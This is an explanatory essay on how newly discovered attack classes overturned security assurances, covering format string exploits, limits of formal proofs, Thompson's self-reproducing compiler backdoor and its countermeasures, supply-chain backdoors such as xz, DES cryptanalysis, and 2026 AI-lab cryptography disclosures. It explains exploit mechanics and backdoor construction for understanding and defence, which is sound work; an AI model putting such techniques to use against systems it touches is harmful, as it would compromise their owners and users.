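# Newly discovered attack classes that overturned earlier security assurances

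## What is an attack class, and what can a security assurance promise?

Computer security is the work of keeping a computer system doing what its owners intend while someone else tries to make it do something different. Nobody can try every attack on a system before using it, so the people who build and buy systems rely on security assurances, which are reasons to believe a system is secure, such as passed tests, expert code review, years without a break-in, or a mathematical proof. Several times, a system has passed every test, review or proof then in use and was still broken by a kind of attack that none of them covered.

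OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers pride themselves on security, is a small example. The developers had been reading its source code file by file since the summer of 1996, and OpenBSD reports on its security page that the system had passed the tests of Ballista, a leading commercial scanner for network security holes, since "day 1". In June 2000 attackers broke wu-ftpd, a popular file server program, in a way that puzzled people at first. On 6 July OpenBSD's Theo de Raadt told a security mailing list that OpenBSD's own file server had the same kind of flaw and that everybody else's might too (de Raadt (2000), in *ftpd and setproctitle()*). In October a list contributor called K2 posted a working attack on another OpenBSD program, fstat. A scanner from the 1990s could hardly have tested for this kind of flaw, because most people in the field learned to recognise it only that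 June.

The flaw comes from a habit of C programmers. C's `printf` function takes a template, called the format string, and fills in each directive that starts with a percent sign from the arguments that follow. The careful way to print a piece of text is `printf("%s", str)`. The shorter `printf(str)` works equally well if the text contains no percent signs, and programmers had used it for years, as Cowan, Barringer and colleagues (2001) explain in *FormatGuard*. But if an outsider supplies the text, they control the template. `printf` cannot check how many arguments the caller passed, so for each directive without a matching argument it reads the next value from the stack, the region of memory where a program keeps working data and the addresses its functions return to.

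Rik Farrow's column *Musings* in ;login: (2000) describes the result. Typing `%x %x %x %x` into a small program with this flaw makes it print four words of its own stack. With enough `%x` directives, the attacker can reach a return address. A rarer directive, `%n`, writes the number of bytes printed so far to the address held in the next word on the stack. The attacker uses it to overwrite the return address, so that when the function finishes, the processor jumps to the attacker's code.

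### Flaws, exploits and classes

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, such as the line in wu-ftpd that hands a user's text to a formatting function. An exploit is a working procedure that uses the flaw to gain something, in this case a command shell with full administrator's rights. An attack class is a family of attacks that work for the same underlying reason. Attacks on the flawed lines in wu-ftpd and OpenBSD's file server belong to one class because both programs let an outsider write the template. An enabling feature is a design choice that makes a class possible, and format string attacks have two: C's unchecked argument lists and the `%n` directive.

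Once somebody has described an attack class, instances of it are often easy to find in code that was already available to read. In a message published by LWN, a programmer reported finding several serious format string bugs in one evening with a one-line search for calls to a logging function. An OpenBSD developer told Williams (2000) that the team had fixed "dozens if not over a hundred" of them. *Detecting Format String Vulnerabilities* reports that dozens of widely deployed, security-critical systems had the flaw.

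A threat model is the list, written or tacit, of what defenders assume an attacker can do. Programmers who wrote `printf(str)` had a tacit one. They knew that a user could type anything, but they assumed that the typed text could not control what `printf` did.

A mitigation makes an attack harder without necessarily removing its cause. StackGuard, one of the best-known mitigations of the period, dealt with buffer overflows, the older class in which a program copies too much input into a fixed space and the excess overwrites the return address. StackGuard puts a marker value, the canary, beside that address and halts the program if the marker has changed. An overflow that reaches the return address also overwrites the canary. A format string attack can change the return address and leave the canary intact, so StackGuard misses it even when working as designed. Cowan and colleagues built FormatGuard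 to stop format string attacks by counting the arguments passed to `printf`, which `printf` cannot do itself. It stopped six of the eight live exploits they tried. One of the two it missed was the attack on wu-ftpd, the program that had first drawn attention to the new class. FormatGuard failed there because wu-ftpd contains its own rewritten copy of the `printf` functions and never calls the protected ones.

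### Five kinds of assurance

Testing is the most common source of assurance. A test runs the program on some input and applies a rule, called the test oracle, to decide whether something has gone wrong. A pass shows that the program did nothing the oracle forbids on that input. Any broader conclusion assumes that untried inputs behave like the tried ones and that the oracle would detect the harm. Fuzzing, which feeds a program enormous numbers of machine-generated inputs, makes the first assumption more plausible than a hand-written test suite does. But Murray and van Oorschot (2018) point out in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* that fuzzing gives assurance only if the program in use never reaches a state the fuzzer did not visit. They guess that the chance of meeting this condition is vanishingly small for any non-trivial program.

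The oracle can also be too narrow. Around 1990, a decade before the attack on wu-ftpd, a team feeding random characters to Unix utilities crashed a command shell because of a stray `%8f` in a `printf` template. They traced the cause correctly and recommended the right repair, but because they were looking for crashes and hangs, they classified the bug as an odd interaction between two parts of the shell rather than as a new class of attack.

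Source-code review establishes that competent people read the code and recognised nothing in it as dangerous. It assumes that they know what dangerous code looks like and that the running program matches the source. OpenBSD's developers write that new classes of flaw emerged during their audit, and that they often had to reread code they had already audited to look for them. They did one such rereading in July 2000. De Raadt recalled that the team had checked its `printf` calls about three years earlier and was now finding a few it had missed, along with families of error and logging functions that might have the same problem. One participant estimated that the work took three developers about 50 hours.

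The auditors routinely repaired every bug they saw without asking whether anyone could exploit it. This good habit closed a number of holes before anyone knew they were exploitable, but it could also leave users unaware that a fix mattered for security. K2 complained that the team had fixed fstat without issuing a warning, and Miller (2000) replied in *Re: OpenBSD Security Advisory* that the auditors had not thought such flaws exploitable. Without a warning, people running the existing release had no reason to update.

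Public scrutiny, or a record of surviving attack, establishes only that nobody has published a break so far. Treating it as evidence of security means assuming that capable people looked in the right place and would have reported what they found. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that one observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. He mentions that he has used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which is equally consistent with the password being good and with nobody having tried to guess it. For wu-ftpd, the record was very weak evidence of security. According to FreeBSD's *wu-ftpd port contains remote root compromise* (2000), the flaw was in version 2.6.0 and earlier versions, and the programmer with the one-line search thought it prudent to assume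 that attackers already had a private stock of format string exploits.

Formal proof is a mathematical demonstration that a program meets its specification, and within its limits it is far stronger than other kinds of assurance. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its proofs cover every possible input and, according to its developers, imply that the kernel is free of whole classes of common programming errors, such as buffer overflows. But a proof applies to a model of the system, and somebody has to make sure that the real machine and the real attacker behave as the model assumes. For example, one of the conditions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is that any driver whose device can write to memory directly must be formally verified. In their FAQ, seL4's developers advise readers who are worried about the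 proof to worry about the assumptions instead.

Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three meanings of "secure": withstanding the attacks that actually occur over some period, withstanding all possible attacks, and withstanding every attack available to an adversary with stated powers. Proofs concern the third meaning, but Murray and van Oorschot argue that the public hears the second. In February 2018 they found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words like "unhackable" and "bug free". seL4's main correctness theorem is also hard to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal methods, needed about a week's work to understand it well enough to give two lectures on it.

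Statistical test scores are the usual assurance for systems that learn from data, because nobody can write a full specification to prove such systems against. If a classifier mislabels 200 of 10,000 randomly drawn images, its error rate on images drawn the same way is 2%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. Even when a system passes *n* random trials without a failure, the largest failure rate *p* compatible with that result at the 95% level solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/*n*. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. These estimates assume that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. A failure that random drawing would produce once in a billion tries is very unlikely to appear in the test, but someone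 who knows how to construct the input can cause it every time.

### How a correct proof can leave a system open

An attack on a proved system does not refute the proof. Murray and van Oorschot distinguish a proof, which is deductive and concerns a model, from the claim that "this machine is secure", which needs evidence from the real world. An attack can succeed when the proof relies on an assumption that is false of the real machine. Proofs about software normally assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. Rowhammer violates this assumption on real hardware by repeatedly accessing rows of memory until bits flip in neighbouring rows. Every theorem that relied on the assumption remains true of the model, but it does not show that the affected hardware is secure.

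An assurance can also fail because what was proved is true but too narrow, as happened with Wi-Fi. Vanhoef's (2017) conference slides, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, list the assurances behind WPA2, the protocol that protects most wireless networks: a proof that the key agreed between device and router stays secret, a proof that the encryption is sound, and more than a decade with no attack apart from password guessing. Vanhoef and Frank Piessens nevertheless broke WPA2 without guessing any password.

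*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) lays out the steps of the attack. A device and a router agree on a key by exchanging four messages. When the third arrives, the device installs the key, sets a counter to zero, and sends the fourth as confirmation. It then encrypts each packet with the key and the current counter value, which serves as a nonce, a number it must never use twice with the same key. An attacker sitting between the two blocks the fourth message, so the router sends the third again. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets the counter to zero, so the next packets reuse old nonces. The key and nonce together generate a stream of bits that the sender combines with the message by XOR (⊕). If two messages *m*₁ and *m*₂ are encrypted with the same stream, combining the encrypted texts *c*₁ and *c*₂ cancels the stream (*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂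 = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂), and anyone who knows or can guess one message can read the other.

Neither proof contained a mistake. The encryption proof assumed that nonces never repeat, as Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) explains, and the attack makes them repeat. The handshake proof established that the key stays secret, which is true even during the attack, but it did not address how often a device might install the key. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* gives evidence of how narrow the requirements were. Computer models of WPA2 that are open to the attack violate none of the security properties the standard demands, so checking the models against those properties would not have revealed the flaw.

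The two failures need different repairs. When an assumption turns out to be false, the assurance no longer holds, and the assumption must be made true or dropped. An assurance that is true but covers too little still holds for what it covers, but another is needed for the rest. Providing that second assurance for Wi-Fi proved difficult. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one, and in 2018 the same two researchers bypassed both. A model detailed enough to show the attacks came only in 2020, when Cremers and colleagues published one that lets the attacker exploit repeated nonces and proved that a later set of patches stops the attacks.

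A security assurance can fail even when its limits are stated honestly. In November 2012 a team finished a proof, which took three and a half person-years, that the seL4 kernel stops information leaking between programs it is supposed to keep apart. The team warned in writing that if someone moved the kernel to a new processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them when switching programs, information could leak in a way the proof would miss. Murray and van Oorschot recount that within a month Anna Lyons found this kind of leak on the processor already used for the proof. The proof's model of the processor had left out a small piece of state because the kernel never read it. The team then proved a similar property using a fuller model. The proof still does not cover timing leaks, and Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, acknowledges that the hardware model does not capture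 every channel.

### A working definition of a new class

In Herley's notation, *G* is the set of systems that meet every security goal anyone has written down, and *Y* is the set that will in fact avoid harm. Relying on the goals means claiming that *G* lies inside *Y*. If an attacker harms a system in *G* with a new class of attack that the goals don't cover, that system is not in *Y*, and the claim is false.

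For now, an attack class is new if the existing tests, run perfectly, would not have reported it. "Run perfectly" excludes oversights. A buffer overflow in wu-ftpd published in February 1999 belonged to an old class, and a flawless search for overflows would have caught it. The same search would have missed the format string bug. The definition does not settle whose tests count. OpenBSD's auditors had checked their `printf` calls years before most people had heard of the problem, so part of what they missed was, for them, an ordinary oversight.

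AI developers judge the safety of their models partly by evaluation suites, which are fixed or semi-fixed collections of tests. If those suites cover only failures that people have already imagined, a model could pass all of them and still be vulnerable to an attack class that nobody has thought of. It is an open question whether the suites are limited in this way and whether anything could be done about it.

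## Why is reading the source code not enough to rule out a backdoor?

Source-code review assumes that the program people run matches the source that reviewers read. But the computer runs an executable, a file of machine instructions that few people can read. Another program, the compiler, translates the source into that executable. If the compiler adds a backdoor, a hidden way into the system for anyone who knows the secret, reviewers can understand every line of the source and still miss it.

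A compromised compiler is hard to replace because programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles. The source of the Unix C compiler, for example, is a C program. Compiling it requires a working C compiler, normally an earlier version of the same one. The first version had to be produced another way, but every later one is built with an older executable.

### Thompson's three stages

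Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, based an attack on this line of descent. His Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), builds up the attack in three stages.

The first is a program that prints its own source code. This looks impossible, because the program would have to contain its own text, which would contain the text again, and so on. The trick is to store the text once, with a placeholder where the stored text itself belongs. One line of Python does it:

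`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The last instruction prints `s` with a copy of `s` in place of `%r`, so the output is the same line again. Thompson notes that such a program can contain any amount of extra code and reproduce that too.

In the second stage, a compiler retains information that is no longer in its source code. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. Suppose a compiler's developers want to add `\v` to the language, and write source that amounts to "on reading `\v`, produce `\v`". The existing compiler rejects this because it doesn't yet support `\v`. So they write 11 instead, compile, install the result, and only then change the 11 to `\v`. The number is then no longer in the source, but each new compiler inherits it from the executable that compiled it.

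The third stage passes on a backdoor in the same way. Thompson adds a check to the compiler that recognises the source of the login program and compiles it so that it also accepts a password he knows. Anybody reading the compiler's source would notice this, so he adds a second check that recognises the compiler's own source and uses the self-reproducing trick to insert both checks into the output. He compiles this version once, installs the executable as the official compiler, and restores the clean source.

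Suppose a suspicious administrator reads the source of the login program and the compiler and finds both clean. To be safe, she recompiles the compiler, but the only compiler she has is the installed one, which inserts both checks into the new copy. When she uses that copy to recompile the login program, it inserts the backdoor again. No source file contains the flaw, so even a perfect reader would not find it there.

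Ordinary testing won't reveal the backdoor unless the tester happens to type the secret password. The tester could try to read the compiler's executable, but compilers are large, and an attacker can also corrupt the tools used to inspect executables.

### The Air Force had the idea first

Thompson credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers to help him find it. The document was Karger and Schell (1974), *Multics Security Evaluation*. In it, two US Air Force officers reported on their attempts to break into Multics, a time-sharing operating system with an unusually strong design for its day. They called a backdoor a "trap door" and examined where an intruder might hide one. Program listings reveal a trap door in the source code but not one that is only in the executable, although recompiling that part of the system removes the second kind.

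Reading a program's source code would not reveal a trap door that the compiler adds. Most of the Multics core was written in PL/I, and Karger and Schell pointed out that the PL/I compiler could detect when it was compiling part of that core and insert a trap door. Since the compiler was itself written in PL/I, the trap door could also copy itself into the new compiler when someone recompiled it. They estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out, and thought that even several hundred times as much would be trivial for a foreign intelligence service.

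They did not build the compiler trap door, but they did plant simpler ones. One gave any caller who supplied a 72-bit key access to the whole privileged core. Trying every key at a billion per second would take about 150,000 years. In *Thirty Years Later*, a commentary on the reprinted report, Karger and Schell (2002) recall that the manufacturer, Honeywell, unknowingly delivered another trap door to the Pentagon, whose contract required source code so that it could recompile the system. Karger and Schell had left this one an instruction short of being harmful. They hinted at it in their published report, but it still took about a year for anyone to find it, during a security audit at General Motors.

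The 1974 report already described the self-preserving compiler backdoor. Thompson worked out how to make it reproduce itself, built it, and made it famous.

### What the original code shows

At a Linux conference in March 2023, Thompson said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked for it. Russ Cox, a programmer who had worked on the Go language, then asked for it and published it in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), with annotations and an emulator in which anyone can run it.

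Thompson's backdoor is only 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. It edits a program's source text as the compiler reads it in, rather than manipulating the compiler's internal representation of the program, as Cox had expected. When it finds the line of the login program that encrypts the typed password, it appends code that accepts `codenih` as the password for any existing account. To avoid discovery, it does nothing if a programmer asks the compiler to print the text at that point. File dates and compatibility with old Unix versions show that Thompson wrote it between June 1974 and June 1975, within about a year of the Air Force report and long before the lecture.

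Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed the backdoor. Thompson had let another group at Bell Labs copy the compiler, and Cox, after comparing many tellings, concludes that the group realised something was wrong because their compiler grew each time it compiled itself. Later accounts often say that nobody ever detected the attack. Thompson told Cox that a bug added one zero byte per generation. The group eventually stopped the backdoor from reproducing and got a clean compiler, though by Thompson's account they never learned what had been wrong. The surviving code lacks this bug. When Cox ran it, the clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the backdoored one 12,918, so anyone with a clean copy could have seen the difference at once.

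### Wheeler's reply: compile it twice

The administrator's problem is that she has only one compiler. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), first presented in 2005, shows what she can do with a second. Wheeler credits the basic idea to a short posting by Henry Spencer in 1998.

Call the suspect compiler's executable *A*, its published source *s*, and the second compiler *T*. Write c(*s*, *X*) for the executable that compiler *X* produces from *s*. In the simplest case, where *A* is supposed to have compiled itself, the procedure is:

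1. Compile *s* with *A* and check that the result is *A* again, so c(*s*, *A*) = *A*. This confirms that the build is repeatable. A backdoored compiler passes as well.
2. Compile *s* with *T* to get a new compiler, *B* = c(*s*, *T*).
3. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*, to get *C* = c(*s*, *B*).
4. Compare *C* with *A*. They must match bit for bit.

*B* will almost certainly not match *A*, because different compilers choose different machine instructions. But if *A* is honest, *A* and *B* are two translations of the same source and should behave identically. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints 2+2. Two compilers turn it into different executables, but both executables print 4. A compiler's output is another executable, so *A* and *B* should produce the same file when given *s*. If *A* contains Thompson's backdoor, *B* does not, because *A* wasn't used to make it. *C* is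 then clean too, and the comparison fails.

If an older compiler with different source produced *A*, the defender first compiles that older source with *T*, then uses the result to compile *s*.

The second compiler can be slow, optimise badly and even contain malicious code, as long as nothing in it alters the result of this test. It must compile the source correctly, including any non-standard features the source relies on. The defender also has to trust the machine and the comparison tool. The compiler under test must be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input.

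Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), proves that, under these assumptions, a match means the source and executable correspond. He also tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler used for much free software. Another of the four was a small Lisp compiler that he knew to be corrupt, and the method detected the corruption.

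A mismatch is harder to interpret. Wheeler found that organisations often fail even step 1 because they have not recorded everything that went into the original build. If the results match, both compilers could still contain the same backdoor, although repeating the test with more compilers from unrelated sources makes this less likely. The source code itself could also be malicious, so somebody still has to read it.

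Thompson concluded that you cannot trust code you did not entirely write yourself. That is too pessimistic about compilers, because Wheeler's method lets a defender use two compilers written by strangers, provided the strangers have not corrupted both in the same way. But Thompson also warned about backdoors in microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. Wheeler's method assumes a trusted machine, and that assumption fails if every step runs on the same corrupt hardware.

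### Reproducible and bootstrappable builds

Wheeler's comparison works only if the same source produces the same bits every time, but many build systems insert the date, the directory or the user's name into the output. Even when Cox rebuilt Thompson's tiny compiler, the first two backdoored versions differed by six bytes because each contained the name of its source file. A build without such differences is reproducible, so outsiders can recompile a published program and check that the result matches the published file.

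In May 2026, Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, began blocking new packages that its rebuilding service cannot reproduce, as well as existing ones that stop being reproducible, according to Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*. Debian may grant exceptions. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, explains that earlier tests built a package twice in different environments and compared the results. The new service tries to recreate the files that Debian distributes, which is the only way rebuilding can reveal a compromised build machine.

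Progress elsewhere is uneven. In Nix, another software distribution, up to 93% of packages were bit-for-bit reproducible in 2024, according to a study by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann in the June report from Reproducible Builds. The main registry of Python packages is far behind. The July report describes work by Dietrich and colleagues, who studied 12,180 popular releases with two automated rebuilding tools. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published files. Many of the differences were harmless, and a comparison program that ignores these accepted 60.2% and 78.9%, respectively, of the rebuilds whose source was equivalent.

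Reproducibility alone doesn't defeat Thompson's attack. If everyone rebuilds with the same corrupt compiler, their corrupt files will match. Muto and Suzaki make this point in another paper summarised in the June report.

Bootstrappable builds reduce the set of executables that people must trust before they can compile anything. GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, used to start from about 250 megabytes of them, too much for anyone to inspect. As GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes, it can now start from a 357-byte program that a person could check by hand. This program turns pairs of typed hexadecimal digits into bytes. Guix uses it to build a slightly better tool of the same kind, then a series of assemblers and small C compilers, and eventually GCC. The chain uses no ready-made compiler that could pass on a backdoor, although people must still trust the processor and operating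 system it runs on. In January 2026 developers added a version of this chain to NixOS, another Linux distribution, as Nieuwenhuizen (2026) reported in *Please review the draft for January's report*.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

The Induc virus, which researchers discovered in 2009, is the closest real-world counterpart to Thompson's attack. It altered installations of the compiler for Delphi, a programming language for Windows, so that every program they compiled carried the virus. When another Delphi programmer ran one of those programs, the virus altered that person's installation too. Induc therefore spread between developers' machines inside finished programs and, unlike Thompson's attack, did not depend on the compiler compiling itself.

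In the 2015 XcodeGhost incident, attackers put altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, on Chinese file-sharing sites. Developers who downloaded them built iPhone apps that contained malicious code, even though the developers' own source was clean. The apps did not infect other copies of Xcode, and a developer could end the problem by installing the genuine version from Apple.

In 2024, a backdoor came to light in xz, a compression library common on Linux. A maintainer of the project had hidden the malicious code in what looked like ordinary test files, without using a corrupt compiler. The script that extracted the code and built it into the library was in the release archives but not in the public repository, where most reviewers would look. A distribution that rebuilt xz from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, so a rule like Debian's would not have stopped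 it.

Detecting this kind of substitution means comparing each release with the repository it supposedly came from, which is laborious at scale. Li and colleagues, whose work also appears in the July Reproducible Builds report, tried to match 2,984 Python packages to the exact repository versions behind them. The usual method, which relies on version labels, failed for 15% of the packages and left more than 10.3 million repository changes to check. Matching by file content cut that number to under 65,000.

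## What happens when an attack class is known in secret before it is public?

Karger and Schell published the idea of a compiler trap door in 1974, so anyone who read their report could start guarding against it. By that year, a team at IBM knew of a new way to attack ciphers but kept it secret. The team used this knowledge to strengthen the cipher it was designing, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the main cipher in commercial use for over two decades. Outsiders did not publish the attack until 1990.

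### How DES works

Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, recounts in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the work began when a banking customer asked IBM to encrypt cash-machine data. He warns readers that he has strong opinions about the cipher's history.

DES encrypts 64 bits of message at a time under a 56-bit secret key. It splits each block into two halves and puts them through 16 rounds. In each round it combines one half with some of the key bits by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. It feeds the result through eight S-boxes, small lookup tables that each turn six bits into four, then XORs their output into the other half. Writing *m*ᵢ for the successive halves, *k*ᵢ for the key bits used in round *i*, and *f* for everything the round does with them:

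*m*ᵢ₊₁ = *m*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *f*(*k*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ)

The S-boxes are the only non-linear part of the cipher. Without them, an attacker could write the whole cipher as a set of linear equations and solve for the key.

### Differential cryptanalysis

Differential cryptanalysis attacks DES by encrypting two messages and following the difference between them. This gets around the unknown key bits, which alter the input to every S-box and immediately stop an attacker from tracing a single known message. The attack requires chosen plaintext, meaning the attacker must get a machine holding the secret key to encrypt messages the attacker chooses.

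Let *a* and *b* be the six message bits that reach a particular S-box in the two encryptions, and let *k* be the six key bits. The S-box receives *a* ⊕ *k* in one case and *b* ⊕ *k* in the other. The difference between these inputs is

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

because anything XORed with itself is zero. The key has cancelled out. The attacker knows how the two inputs differ without knowing either of them.

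The output difference is less certain but far from random. Coppersmith's example is an input difference of 110100 in the first S-box. The 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs with this difference. One pair is 000100 and 110000, which the published table turns into 1101 and 1111, so the outputs differ by 0010. Across all 32 pairs, only eight of the 16 possible output differences occur, and 0010 occurs for eight pairs. An attacker who predicts 0010 is therefore right with probability 1/4, compared with 1/16 if all 16 differences were equally likely.

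To get from one S-box to the whole cipher, the attacker XORs the round equations for the two messages *m* and *m*′. Writing Δ for a difference:

Δ*m*ᵢ₊₁ = Δ*m*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ [*f*(*k*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ) ⊕ *f*(*k*ᵢ, *m*′ᵢ)]

An attacker who knows the differences in the two current halves can guess the most likely S-box output differences and calculate the next difference. Repeating this step gives a probable pattern of differences through the rounds. An S-box that receives no difference produces none, so it adds no uncertainty. An S-box that receives a difference is called "active", and the probability of the whole pattern is roughly the product of the probabilities at the active S-boxes.

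The best pattern against DES has three neighbouring S-boxes active in every second round and none in the others. In each active round, all three must turn different inputs into identical outputs, which happens with probability 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found ways to avoid matching the first and last few rounds, which leaves twelve rounds, six of them active. The probability that all six succeed is (1/234)⁶, or about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴ (2⁴⁷), so their attack needs about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages.

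The attacker recovers key bits from the last round of the cipher. Gilmore (1990), in *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"*, explained this step to an internet newsgroup after Shamir had presented the method at a conference. Suppose the first S-box turned a difference of 110100 into 0010 in that round. Its input must have been one of the 16 values in the eight pairs that produce this change. The attacker can see the message bits that entered the round, and XORing them with those 16 values leaves 16 candidates for six key bits instead of 64. Other pairs of messages give other lists, and the attacker keeps the candidates that recur.

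### What IBM did with the secret

The IBM team called the method the "T attack" and wrote design rules to defeat it. For any nonzero input difference, at most eight of the 32 pairs could share an output difference, so the example above is at the limit. If two inputs differed in one bit, their outputs had to differ in at least two, which spreads a small difference to more S-boxes in neighbouring rounds. The designers also saw that three neighbouring S-boxes gave an attacker the best chance, so they arranged the tables to make that pattern as unlikely as they could.

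The government published the whole cipher but not these rules. Coppersmith says the rules stayed secret after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, because publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis. The method worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if it had become public.

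Outsiders discovered the technique in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against a four-round version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. The next year Shamir demonstrated an attack on DES cut down to eight rounds but did not explain it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. At first their attack beat exhaustive search, which tries every key, only if DES had 15 rounds or fewer. With all 16, it took about 2⁵⁸ steps, compared with 2⁵⁶ for exhaustive search. The improved version that needs 2⁴⁷ messages came in 1992. Coppersmith objects that even comparing 2⁴⁷ with 2⁵⁶ makes the attack look better than it is, because the victim's machine has to encrypt more than 10¹⁵ bytes of the attacker's text, whereas the attacker can try keys on any computer.

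FEAL did much worse than DES. Murphy's attack on the four-round version needed 20 chosen messages, and Biham and Shamir also broke the eight-round version. FEAL's designers could not have known to defend against differential cryptanalysis unless NTT had discovered it privately. The contrast is a little unfair, since eight-round DES also fell. Better evidence of IBM's foresight is that almost any change Biham and Shamir made to DES weakened it, even reordering its eight S-boxes. In August 1990, Gilmore guessed from this, and from the fact that 16 rounds was just enough, that DES's designers had known about the attack or something like it. Coppersmith's paper confirmed the guess four years later.

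### What outsiders and insiders missed

Many people reasonably suspected that IBM and the NSA kept the design rules secret to hide a trap door. By 1976 a group of academics had worked out several of the rules from the published tables, but without knowing about the attack they could not tell that the structure was a protection rather than a weakness. In his 2004 essay *The Legacy of DES*, Schneier says academics took two decades to understand this. He credits the NSA with the changes that strengthened the cipher, which is hard to reconcile with Coppersmith's description of the design as IBM's work with technical advice from the NSA.

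For well over a decade, outside cryptographers studied DES without publishing the most powerful known method for attacking ciphers of its kind. Their failure to find a shortcut was therefore weak evidence that none existed. DES deserved its users' trust, but for reasons these reviewers didn't know. A cipher like FEAL could also look sound to people who lacked that knowledge.

The critics were right about the key, though. According to Schneier, the NSA had cut its length by more than half, and in 1998 a $220,000 machine found a DES key in a few days by trying every possible key. A longer key would have helped a great deal, although Gilmore had argued that it would make no difference because differential cryptanalysis would still take 2⁵⁸ steps. Collecting enough chosen messages for that attack never became practical, while brute force became cheap.

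The insiders had also missed linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui introduced in 1993. The attacker looks for cases where the XOR of some input bits equals the XOR of some output bits noticeably more or less than half the time. Key bits enter the cipher by XOR, so they either leave such a relation unchanged or reverse it, in the same way for every message. By counting how often the two XORs agree over enough messages, the attacker learns which has happened, and therefore the XOR of certain key bits.

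IBM's rule against this sort of weakness covered only one output bit at a time, so it missed one in the fifth S-box that involves all four. The box's second input bit equals the XOR of its four output bits for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs, rather than the 32 expected by chance. An attacker who guesses that the two differ is right 81% of the time. Coppersmith gives a stronger rule that would cover combinations of output bits, and says that to the best of his recollection it was not among the original criteria.

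Linear cryptanalysis worked better against DES than differential cryptanalysis, needing about a tenth as much text, which the attacker only had to know, not choose. Coppersmith still considered it much harder than trying every key, and thought that IBM's weaker rule had helped protect DES against it. The team had prepared thoroughly for differential cryptanalysis but apparently didn't know about linear cryptanalysis.

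### The disclosures of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They say the public faces no immediate threat and the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand a future quantum computer. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

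The government had made the first statements on 2 December, when the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said that discoveries by AI companies affected some cryptography in use, but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. None of these statements names a weakened algorithm. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that a 3 December notice from NIST, the agency responsible for civilian cryptography standards, doesn't name one either.

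Outsiders had little information, so they read the official advice for clues, as Gilmore had done with the design of DES. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA wanted operators to look for elliptic curves other than the large curves P-384 and P-521, but did not single out RSA, an older system that is also common. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a calculation, using points on a curve, that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, concluded that the popular 256-bit curves are probably much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. Earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so he would expect to see them in the advisory even if there were no new attack.

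Two later reports favour Valsorda's reading, though neither is first-hand. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, one of the most common curves, was "broken". He notes that cryptographers use the word for anything weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet exploit it. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, passes on a rumour that breaking an *N*-bit curve now takes about 2 to the power *N*/3 steps, down from about 2 to the power *N*/2. For a 256-bit curve, that would mean 2⁸⁵ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, several trillion times fewer. Cook roughly estimates that one such attack would cost between $10 million and $1 billion. A 384-bit curve would then be about as strong as people had thought a 256-bit curve was.

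Nobody has disclosed whether the technique is a new attack class or an improvement on an old one. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery "new" and "valid". But an improvement on an old attack could also be called new, and the NSA could have known about the discovery before the public did.

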